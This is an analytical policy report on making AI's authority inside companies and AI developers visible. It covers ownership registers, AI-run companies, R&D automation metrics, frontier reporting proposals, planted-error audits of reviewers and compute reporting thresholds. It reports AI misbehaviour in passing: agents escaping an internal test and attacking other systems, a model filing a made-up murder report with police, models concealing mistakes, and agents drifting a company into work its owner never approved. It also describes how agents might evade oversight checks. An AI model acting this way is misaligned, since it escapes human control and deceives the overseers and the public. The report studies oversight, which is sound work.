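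The researchers found 3,773 providers in 182 countries through web searches and sent them 7,466 emails in the names of 21 fictitious consultants. Every consultant wanted a company and some confidentiality, and nearly all asked which identity documents the provider would need. The researchers randomly assigned the version each provider received. In the baseline email, the writer was from a country with little corruption, such as Denmark. In another version, the writer lived in a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement, an obvious corruption risk. In a third, the writer came from a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions cited the rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for secrecy. The researchers counted a reply as compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document.

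Of the providers' replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none. One American provider wanted only "the name you want for your new company". Among American providers that answered, 41.5 percent required no documents, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Only 10 of the 1,722 providers in the American sample asked for certified documents. The corruption email was about as likely as the baseline email to get an offer of an untraceable company. The terrorism email got fewer such offers, but still got some. Telling providers about the international rule made no real difference, but mentioning the American tax authority cut the share of American providers offering an undocumented company from 11.1 to 7.6 percent.

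Half the international emails and more than three-quarters of the American ones got no answer. If providers had ignored them out of caution, the system would be working better than the replies suggest. The researchers tested this by sending the silent firms a harmless note that asked little more than whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so suspicion does not explain most of the silence.

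The experiment measured only offers. The team never bought a company, because signing the papers in a false name would have been a crime. Some providers might have asked for documents later. The American figures reflect a gap in the law more than disobedience, since the United States did not license or regulate these firms.

A second round in 2020 and 2021 found no improvement. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compare the two:

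| Response to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Offer with no identity document | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Offer with some identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer with certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |

The second column adds up to slightly more than 100, so at least one figure in it must be slightly off. The researchers call their conclusions tentative, because firms had entered and left the trade and the second search for providers was more thorough. They also found what they describe as a relatively strong link between providers' behaviour in the first round and a score for each country's laws. But the score accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation between countries, so providers can still be careless in a country with good laws.

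Neither round tested official registers of beneficial owners, the main reform of the decade, because companies could file with these registers without showing anyone a document. The United Kingdom was an early champion of the registers. Its own register of "persons with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, has included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Such entries are good evidence that nobody was checking, but they are little help in estimating how many entries were false, because an ordinary name belonging to the wrong person would attract no attention.

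In November 2025 the United Kingdom began checking the identities of company directors and persons with significant control. The checks should remove obviously fake names, such as "Mr XXXXXX", from the register. They will do less to reveal nominees, who lend their names to companies that someone else controls, or owners who have stopped directing their companies, because both can pass the checks with genuine passports.

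### Companies with nobody in control

LoPucki considers the extreme case of a company with no human controller. He accepts Bayern's method of putting an American LLC under software control, and argues that algorithms can lawfully have sole control of most kinds of company in most countries. Such a company can satisfy formation law because the short certificate that creates it need not include who will make the decisions. People who deal with the company afterwards see an ordinary business.

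*Algorithms as Legal Entities* contrasts an LLC that has bound itself to follow an algorithm with an earlier case in which a board gave a vote to an algorithm called VITAL. People largely regarded that vote as a gimmick because humans made the real decisions. In the LLC, the algorithm would make the decisions, and the human agents who sign its contracts would be a formality.

LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, since software has no body to arrest and doesn't fear capture. He was speculating in 2018, and the AI-run businesses known so far don't fit his prediction well. Andon Market, for example, has a shop front and seeks publicity. His account of why governments would struggle to respond is more persuasive and doesn't depend on his prediction about crime.

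American states compete to sell company charters, and a founder can choose any state and move the company later. If one state required every company to report which human controls it, founders who objected would form their companies elsewhere, and the state would lose their fees without learning anything about them. Other states would have little reason to copy it. LoPucki thinks this competition leads to "no meaningful regulation at all" and makes it virtually impossible for any government to regulate algorithmic control.

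The Corporate Transparency Act is a partial answer to LoPucki's argument. It applied in every state, so a company could not have avoided it by moving from Delaware to Wyoming, and the appeals court upheld it. The Treasury stopped it on grounds of cost and usefulness. Competition between states may still have had some political influence. In June 2026 more than two dozen Republican attorneys general told the Supreme Court that the power to regulate corporations belongs to the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026). If they had won, companies could again have avoided one state's disclosure rules by moving to another.

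The shell-company experiment also gives LoPucki's argument mixed support. Findley and colleagues calculated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered a company without asking for identification. The number was about 8 in rich countries and about 25 in tax havens. If competition for company fees always weakened the rules, the havens should have had the lowest number. They may have done better because richer governments pressured them, which would mean that outside pressure can overcome competition. The results fit LoPucki's argument better within the United States, where providers in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada, the states that sell the most companies to foreigners, were among the least careful.

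### A true filing about an owner who directs nothing

The company that LoPucki fears might have been easier to find under the original Act than Tarn. Bayern describes two LLCs, each of which is the other's only member, so no individual controls either one or owns 25 percent of it. A truthful report would have left the space for beneficial owners blank, and an examiner could have searched for blanks. Under the 2026 rule, a blank is no longer a useful clue, because a foreign company whose owners are all American also files a report that lists no owner. A founder could always have avoided leaving a blank by paying somebody to hold a quarter of the company.

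Tarn's report would have been complete. It would have named the owner, who holds all the shares, and presumably the two officers, who have the formal authority to run the company. The Act required a company to update its report when the facts in it changed, but none of them changed during the eighteen months of drift.

A better identity check would not help, because nobody has given a false identity. The form records who has the power to control Tarn, but not whether that person uses it. Arbel and colleagues call a link between an AI system's acts and a human owner "thin" identity. A register of owners can supply no more than that.

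An ownership register could still point investigators towards some heavily automated businesses. Suppose it lists one person as solely in control of 400 active companies. Working 160 hours a month, that person could give each company 24 minutes. Either other people are running the companies, and some of them may belong on the register, or software is running them. A professional nominee would produce the same pattern, so an investigator would have to ask which it was. Investigators would need to compare filings to see the pattern, and they could not see it if the register is incomplete or FinCEN deletes most of it.

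### Could "substantial control" include an AI system?

The existing definition of a beneficial owner excludes AI systems because it covers only an *individual* who owns enough of the company or exercises substantial control over it, and an AI system is not an individual in law. Congress could extend the definition to AI systems for reporting purposes without giving them any rights. The Treasury probably could not make this change alone, and under its current exemptions the change would apply to only about 28,000 foreign companies.

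Suppose Congress did it anyway. Tarn would have to add an entry for its agents, and the form would require a name, an address and an identity document, which the agents don't have. The company could give the name of the model and its supplier. A regulator would then know whom to ask for records, but still wouldn't know who could answer for the company's conduct, and identifying that person is the main purpose of naming an owner. Suppliers also replace their models often, and an agent can start copies of itself. If Tarn had to report each change, it would file a stream of updates, and an important one, such as a new power to enlarge the cloud account, would look like all the others.

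Deciding which systems count would be harder. Software that sets prices or approves loans already has a large influence on what some companies do, but their directors would not expect it to count as a controller. The rule for foreign investment funds offers a narrower test. If several non-Americans control such a fund, it reports only the one with "the greatest authority over the strategic management of the entity", according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026). This test would exclude most pricing software, but it would also exclude Tarn's agents, at least on paper, because strategy is legally the owner's responsibility. The agents changed Tarn's strategy through thousands of small purchases that nobody had labelled as strategic.

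A more workable amendment would keep the word "individual" and also require the company to name the person who can stop its AI systems and give the date that person last changed the systems' instructions. Tarn's owner could supply the name at once but would have to look up the date. It might be eighteen months old, which would prove nothing by itself, since a satisfied owner has no reason to change the instructions, but it would give an examiner a reason to call.

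### Repeating the experiment with AI applicants

Nobody knows how incorporation agents would treat an applicant that was openly software, and a new round of the email experiment could find out fairly cheaply. It might use four versions of the same request:

- a human consultant who will run the company, as in the original baseline;
- a human owner who explains that AI agents will run it and hold its bank login;
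- an AI agent that applies on behalf of a named human owner;
- an AI agent that names no human at all.

In the first round, 8.7 percent of all emails led to an offer with no identity document. The researchers would need about 1,160 emails per version to detect a fall to 5.7 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of finding a real difference. The total, about 4,600, is fewer than they sent in the first round.

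If providers answered the fourth version as readily as the first, LoPucki's worry about formation would be right in practice as well as in law. If they insisted on a human's passport, that would show that even a crude identity rule forces a person into the process. Mona, the agent running the café in Stockholm, faced a similar obstacle when suppliers asked for a BankID, which it could not have. The second and third versions would show whether providers who receive valid papers also ask who will be in charge. In the earlier results, providers took little notice of a procurement consultant from a corrupt country, so they seem unlikely to ask.

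The researchers could go further by using real volunteers as owners instead of invented consultants, so that every document was genuine and the companies could be formed lawfully. The volunteers would hand daily operations to agents for a year and privately record how much they knew about what the agents did. The researchers could then compare those records with what the providers, banks and registers held on each company. The study would be slow, and volunteers who know about it may watch the agents more closely than ordinary owners would. But it would provide the first figures on how often the owner on file can say what an AI-run company has been doing.

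## Can an organization report how much authority its AI systems hold?

An ownership filing does not show who makes a company's decisions, so a regulator could ask the company how much its AI systems decide and how well people check them. A truthful answer would come closer to exposing drift than anything else the company could file. AI developers have done the most to work out how to answer, because they are handing their own research to AI systems. They use the term "AI research automation" for the share of AI development work that AI systems do themselves.

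### What a developer could count

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Their main concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check while leaving fewer people who know the code well enough to check it. It can also narrow it, because AI agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not accept.

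| Metric | What it counts | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI performance on tasks such as replicating papers | Developers, outside testers | Real work is messier, and answers leak into training data |
| Human comparisons | Results of AI, human and mixed teams | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Sabotage drills | Share of staged sabotage that the company's checks catch | Developer | Staged attempts may not resemble real ones |
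| Misalignment tests | Deception, sabotage or cheating by models | Developers, outside testers | Models increasingly recognize tests |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given result | Developers, partly outsiders | Better data or larger scale may be the cause |
| Staff surveys | Time that staff think AI saves them | Developer | People misjudge their own productivity |
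| Major decisions | AI's part in launching training runs or releasing models | Developer | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations |
| Use of time | Hours spent on research and on directing or reviewing AI | Developer | Hours do not measure attention |
| Defect reviews | Share of AI outputs with defects, by type of human review | Developer | Later checks also miss errors |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine the work | Developer | AI systems may hide their attempts |
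| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Developer, partly public | Funding and hiring markets also change it |
| Use of compute | Split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Developer, rough outside estimates | Customer demand also changes it |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Developer's accounts | Chip prices and larger training runs raise it |
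| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Developer | Exceptions may be easy to get, and approval "perfunctory" |

Developers hold nearly all of this data, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organizations corroborate the results or collect some of the data themselves. Many of the figures also lag behind events, so there may be little time left to act once one looks alarming.

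The sabotage drills and defect reviews reveal the most about human direction because they measure whether checking works as well as whether it happens. They are also among the harder measures to carry out. Chan and colleagues consider four metrics promising for confidential reports to governments: AI's part in major decisions, subversion incidents, the use of compute and capital share. Neither the drills nor the reviews are on that list. A government that collected only those four metrics would learn a lot about how much AI systems do, but less about whether anyone notices when they do their work badly.

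Two of the simpler metrics would have diverged at Tarn, where the permission list would have stayed the same for eighteen months while compute use changed sharply. But a filing that used the agents' own labels would have listed the tests under "optimization". Chan and colleagues suggest using software to tag each computing job by purpose. At Tarn, that software would have to be outside the agents' control.

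### Anthropic's 26 percent

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure of this kind, its R&D Automation Index. Its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, Claude leads a task when it carries the work from a high-level prompt to a finished result and a human mainly reviews and approves it. Claude has some part in 90 percent of the research, and about 30,000 agents are working inside the company at any time, so even 1,000 full-time supervisors would each have 30 agents to watch.

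The definition of "leads" makes the index fairly informative about how much work reaches people only for approval, but not about what those people do with it. The index would be 26 percent whether reviewers sent half the work back or approved all of it unread.

The ratings are a weaker point because Anthropic's own models made them, as the company acknowledges, and a model may have misjudged how much of the work Claude led. If Anthropic replaces the rating model between two readings, part of any change could come from the new rater. A modest error could not explain the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent, but it might explain a later rise from 26 to 30 percent. Anthropic could reduce both problems by keeping an old rater running alongside the new one, and by asking people to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the model's answers. It plans to give outside evaluators access to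 internal systems comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Outsiders have already checked a related claim. Anthropic has committed to extra precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and in August it said its models had not reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*: Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent from the public version of METR's findings, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing.

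The redactions left the study open to criticism. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, describes critics who thought the study lacked rigour or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR was confident that larger training runs did not explain the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of model training.

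METR measured speed, which is not the same as authority. A laboratory could double its pace with people still in charge, or lose track of its agents while making little progress. The episode is more useful as a warning about thresholds. A few days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the line. If well-informed readers can disagree about whether a company has met its own definition, they would probably also dispute when a legal duty triggered by "dramatic acceleration" takes effect.

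### Filings for AI developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a mandatory version in August 2026. The proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These companies would file reports every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. ARI modeled the reports on those that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they would be largely confidential.

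Each quarterly filing would rest on figures that an auditor can check, mainly the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of activity. Developers could add their own estimates, such as the hours of human research that the AI work replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also have to report what share of autonomous outputs a human examined, and describe their review against a test of "meaningful" oversight. The test includes four conditions:

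- people can and do intervene before an AI system's output enters the wider research;
- the amount and speed of the output leave a supervisor time to assess each separate action;
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- the review procedure keeps humans in material control of autonomous decisions.

The second condition is the easiest to quantify. Tarn's two officers have a little under two minutes for each approval, which might be enough for a stationery order but not for a three-year contract. The fourth condition is close to the question the filing is supposed to answer, and a company could appear to meet it by describing its procedure in the right words.

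For drift, the quarterly filing matters more than the four-day one. The four-day deadline starts only when a company discovers a change, so unnoticed drift never triggers it. The quarterly filing is due either way, so someone has to look for changes. ARI would punish knowingly false statements and missing records, protect companies that correct their errors in good faith, and never penalize a truthful disclosure by itself. This would give an officer who finds something embarrassing a reason to report it.

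ARI returned to the subject in October with a framework that would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By then, a White House task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants developers to voluntarily publish how often humans review or correct each type of task, how much computing goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. It would have Congress protect whistleblowers and require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave. IFP's general criteria for new policy include avoiding a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

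IFP also considers the commercial objections to publication manageable and says public interest in companies' automation outweighs them, which makes its preference for voluntary disclosure harder to defend. Even Anthropic, which went further than most companies by giving METR access, withheld much of the evidence outsiders needed to judge the result. IFP's better argument would be that the metrics are too new for Congress to set in law, although ARI partly answers this by putting only the broad categories in the statute and leaving the measurement rules to the regulator.

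Incident reports would add to both schemes, but they depend on somebody recognizing an incident. According to IFP, California's law makes large developers describe how they manage risks from internal use, but neither it nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped an internal test and attacked other companies' systems in July 2026. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. On 10 October the White House task force told developers to report runaway agents immediately, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Days earlier, Anthropic had revealed that one of its models sent a made-up murder report to the Philadelphia police, and that the company took more than two months to tell the police about it.

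### Three figures for an ordinary company

None of these proposals would apply to Tarn, which trains no frontier models. An equivalent filing for ordinary companies could start with three figures.

The first measure is the share of payments, contracts and hires that AI systems approve without human review. If Tarn's officers review 400 of the 10,000 approvals each month, the share is 96 percent. Tarn should also report the share by value, since an order that enlarges the cloud account can matter more than thousands of routine invoices but counts as only one approval. Payments, contracts and hires also need separate figures. Payments are so much more numerous that a combined figure would hide the difference between a company that reviews every hire but no payments and one that does the reverse.

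The company could also report how many people can halt its AI systems. Tarn would probably answer three, the owner and both officers. But an officer who has never tried may not know which passwords to revoke, or may find that the only instructions are in a file that the agents maintain. A better count would include only people who have stopped the agents in a drill during the past year, without the agents' help. Drills cost money, particularly when customers depend on the service, so a company might stop one part of the business at a time.

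The rate at which reviewers reverse AI decisions is the hardest of the three to interpret. If the officers reverse 2 of the 400 approvals they review, the 0.5 percent rate could mean that the agents make good decisions or that the officers are not paying attention.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Reviewers may be inattentive because people tend to accept what an automated system recommends, a habit psychologists call automation bias. This habit is likely to grow when the system is nearly always right. TRT Haber relays a CNN report that American military aircraft took off because of a false nuclear report from an AI system, before officials noticed the mistake. This is a single second-hand case, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Some errors may also be hard for reviewers to see. Scripps News lists six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, in which models,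 among other things, concealed mistakes and made up a citation. Chan and colleagues write that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

A company can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors instead of relying on a general figure for automation bias. Suppose it mixes 50 approvals with known errors into the real ones over several months and counts how many the officers catch. If real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, dividing the 2 reversals by the catch rate gives an estimate of how many of the 400 approvals were bad. Multiplying by 25 extends the estimate to all 10,000.

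| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | Estimated bad approvals among the 400 | Estimated bad approvals among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | about 2 | about 56 |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 20 | 500 |

The same reversal rate is therefore consistent with a well-run company and with one that makes about nine times as many bad decisions. The test is better at telling attentive reviewers from inattentive ones than at counting errors. With 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 10 percent means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent, but not plausibly 90. The figure of 2 reversals is much less certain. If the long-run average were 2 a month, chance alone would produce none in about one month out of seven, and four or more about as often. Tarn should add up a year of reviews before it relies on the last column. The officers must also choose the 400 at random, or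 the result cannot be applied to the other 9,600.

Several details could spoil the test. If all 50 errors arrive in one month, they will make up a ninth of the items under review, and even a careless officer may become suspicious. The agents must not know which approvals are false, because they could flag the false ones or keep them out of the sample. Somebody has to block each planted payment before the money leaves the account. The company also has an incentive to plant easy errors, such as a duplicate invoice or an extra zero, so that it can report an excellent catch rate.

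Easy errors would be particularly misleading at Tarn, where every invoice was genuine and every payment was within its limit. The test would need to include purchases that are correct in every detail but serve a purpose the owner never approved, such as cloud capacity for a new line of work. An officer who only compares the price with the limit will approve them, but one who asks what the capacity is for may not. An inspector who supplied some of the errors could include such purchases, and could use similar ones at other companies to make the results comparable.

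### Stock-market filings and signed certificates

American law already has two instruments that could be used to report such figures. One is securities disclosure, which requires public companies to report what investors would consider important, or "material". Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose adding a standing section on AI strategy, governance, risks and dependencies to the annual report. They would also require companies to report each material AI incident promptly, modelled on the SEC's 2023 rule for cyberattacks. Their examples include systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers, and the loss of an essential outside model.

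Securities disclosure has already produced some information about AI research automation. Anthropic stated that it might soon reach its own threshold in the registration papers for a planned share sale, where a company has good reason to reveal a risk before an investor can sue over it, though the statement was cautious about what would happen and when. Materiality is also a poor guide to drift, because a company whose agents have quietly moved into a profitable new business may have no loss to report. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that the existing cyber rule gives a public company four business days to report an incident after determining that it is material. The rule therefore has the same weakness as ARI's material-change filing. Alarming behaviour that a company finds in testing may not trigger any duty to disclose.

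The other instrument is certification. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and the finance chief of a public company to certify in each quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, it contains no material misstatement, and that they have evaluated the controls behind it. Management must also assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

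It is hard to tell whether the signatures made company accounts more accurate. The Act also created a new supervisor for auditors and increased penalties, and the scandals had already frightened boards by the time it passed. Comparing accounts from before and after 2002 therefore can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of these other changes. The case for certification rests largely on the incentive it gives executives to ask questions before signing.

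Certification is better suited to disclosing AI authority than a test of what matters to investors, because it already covers whether a company's controls work. If agents approve most payments, the approval procedure is one of those controls. A planted-error test would show an auditor whether the person who clicked "approve" was reading what they approved. But officers certify only "to their knowledge," so Tarn's officers could truthfully certify that they knew of nothing wrong. Requiring them to certify that they ran a particular test, and to report its result, would be more useful, because officers are much less likely to be honestly mistaken about whether they ran a test than about whether they direct the company.

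Neither instrument applies to Tarn today, because it is private. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting, but those changes concerned companies with hundreds or thousands of shareholders, and Tarn has one. To cover Tarn, Congress would have to create a separate duty, perhaps one that begins when AI agents approve more than a set value of payments a year. The certificate could be short. It might state that an inspector supplied 50 errors, that the reviewers caught 31, and that the finance chief stopped the agents in a drill on 4 March.

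## What reports on training runs and computing clusters reveal, and why the American rules lapsed

No law yet requires a certificate like the one imagined for Tarn. The United States government's first reporting requirements for AI developers were based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports on the most powerful AI models and on the groups of computers large enough to train them. Commerce sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. Three states have since passed their own reporting laws, and several competing federal bills were under consideration in December 2026.

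According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Commerce Department wanted to assess which AI capabilities mattered to national defence, how well companies protected them, and how dangerous they were. The department was not looking for companies that humans no longer directed.

### The filing that Commerce proposed

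The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register (2024). It would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and to anyone located in the United States. Each quarter they would have had to email the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that surveys defence industries, if they were doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

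- training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations in one run;
- acquiring, building or coming into possession of a computing cluster whose machines exchange data at more than 300 gigabits a second and could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange intermediate results, so the network speed distinguishes a cluster built for large training runs from a building full of unrelated servers.

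The email only had to identify the activity. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. The questions had to cover training activities and their security, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. BIS could also ask about anything else relevant to national security or a model's safety. A company with nothing further to report had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

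Some of these requirements relate to human control of AI. Commerce's examples of dangerous models included those that could evade human oversight through deception, and it wanted the results of tests for self-replication. But such tests measure what a model can do, and none of the required topics covered what AI systems were already deciding inside the company, although the open-ended category left BIS room to ask.

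The six-month forecast is more useful than the test results for detecting drift. Suppose a developer tells BIS in January that it plans no large runs before July, then in April reports one that began in February. Plans change for good reasons, but an official could ask who changed this one and when. An honest answer might be that a research agent had enlarged a series of experiments until it crossed the threshold, and that the humans found out when they prepared the April filing. Comparing the two filings would be much less useful if agents wrote both and nobody at the company had a plan of their own.

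### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The number of chips depends on the model of chip and on the number format, meaning how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. These are approximate counts for two widely used Nvidia chips, the H100, which was standard when Commerce wrote the proposal, and the later B200:

| Chip | Number format | Peak operations a second | Chips needed for 10²⁰ |
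|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | about 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | about 51,000 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | about 44,000 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 22,000 |

Commerce settled two other details, each of which could have changed the count by a factor of two. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excluded chipmakers' faster ratings for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros. It did not specify the number format. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format a company could use for training, but a company near the threshold would have had a reason to read it differently.

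The cluster and model thresholds fit together. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum for long, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. If a cluster exactly at the threshold achieves 40 percent of its maximum, it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days, to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations. The cluster threshold therefore covers anyone who could complete a reportable run in about a month. It also shows why Commerce wanted forecasts. A run that started on 16 April could be over by 15 May, two months before the next filing on 15 July. Had the company planned it by 15 April, BIS would have known in advance. If the company decided on it a day later, BIS would have learned of it only afterwards.

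Tarn's site is close to the reporting threshold. An H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 80 megawatts could power about 57,000 of them. Such a cluster would reach 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in the 16-bit format and 1.1 × 10²⁰ in the 8-bit one. Tarn would have to file only if the rule is read as counting 8-bit operations.

### What such filings miss

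Suppose Tarn accepts the stricter reading and reports its cluster in the quarter before the drift begins. Under the proposed rule, a company had to report when it acquired or built a cluster, but not when the cluster's use later changed. Over the next eighteen months, Tarn would therefore truthfully confirm to BIS six times that it had nothing to report. BIS might have asked in its first round of questions what the machines were for, but the answer then was "data processing".

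The tests at Tarn were about scheduling, so they were not training runs. If the agents had instead used their 40 megawatts, enough for about 28,600 H100s, to train one large model, they would have reached 10²⁶ operations in a little over 100 days at 40 percent utilization. That would have triggered a report, and one of the officers might have had to learn what "optimization" meant to write it. Even this best case for a computing threshold as a check on drift requires the agents to carry out one very large training run and tell the officers its true size.

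Organizations that run other people's models would not have had to file anything, so the rules would have missed Andon Market and most other AI-run organizations. Anthropic would have had to report the training run for the model behind Luna if it was large enough, but the report might not have shown how many shops the model went on to run.

The size of a training run also does not fully show what the finished system can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, which they call scaffolding. A system's abilities depend partly on this scaffolding and on how much computing power is used to run the system. An agent given better memory, more tools and more time for each problem may take over decisions it could not handle before, without any new training run.

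Training methods also improve. If the computation needed for a given result fell by half each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in the first year would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, an eighth of the threshold. Commerce intended to update its thresholds, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators would find this hard to do well. They propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, whichever models those companies are training. Ball later worked in the Trump White House and then joined OpenAI.

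A company could also divide the work to stay under the thresholds. Commerce defined training broadly enough to include later adjustments to a model, but the threshold applied to "any AI model training run". A developer might claim that successive runs of 9 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations on the same model were separate, even though together they exceed the limit by a fifth. BIS would probably have objected, but the proposed text would not have settled the argument. Two sites that can each perform 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second would fall outside the cluster rule if only a slow link joined them. A company could also spread the work among rented machines, which a separate proposal on cloud customers addressed.

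Splitting wastes money because slow links leave expensive chips idle. In 2024 that expense probably helped deter the few companies covered by the threshold from evading it this way.

### From a survey to a revoked order, 2023 to 2025

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president make sure American industry can meet defence needs. The law allows the government to require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, and it specifically permits studies of what the industrial base can do. The Commerce Department reasoned that makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software would need advanced AI, so the government had to know who was developing it and whether it was reliable.

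BIS sent its first survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning reportable models. They had to answer, and the Federal Register confirms that BIS received information. The law bars publication unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence, so outsiders can't tell what the companies disclosed or how complete it was. Surveying companies the government has already identified is also a poor way to find others. The permanent rule would have required any company that crossed a threshold to report, whether or not BIS knew about it.

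The burden was very small compared with that of other filings. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the forms. FinCEN estimated that its ownership rule took companies 91.5 million hours a year.

California's legislature meanwhile passed SB 1047, which would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut those models down, and hire outside auditors. The bill also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, together with a training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, 18 days after the Commerce proposal appeared. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialized models might be equally dangerous.

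The comment period on the federal proposal closed on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had not issued a final rule by then, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect.

Federal politicians then tried to stop the states from filling the gap. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation, and several House Democrats responded with a bill to repeal it (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*). In June 2026 Congress again considered pre-emption, the replacement of state law by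 federal law. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years but let states regulate what happens once a model is in use.

### Why the federal rule lapsed

The change of government best explains the timing. Trump's party had announced the repeal before the election, and he carried it out within hours of taking office. This was easy because Biden had used an executive order, which a successor can revoke with a signature, without the vote in both chambers needed to repeal a statute. The Treasury took much longer to strip the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress had passed, of most of its effect, and states could still sue to restore it.

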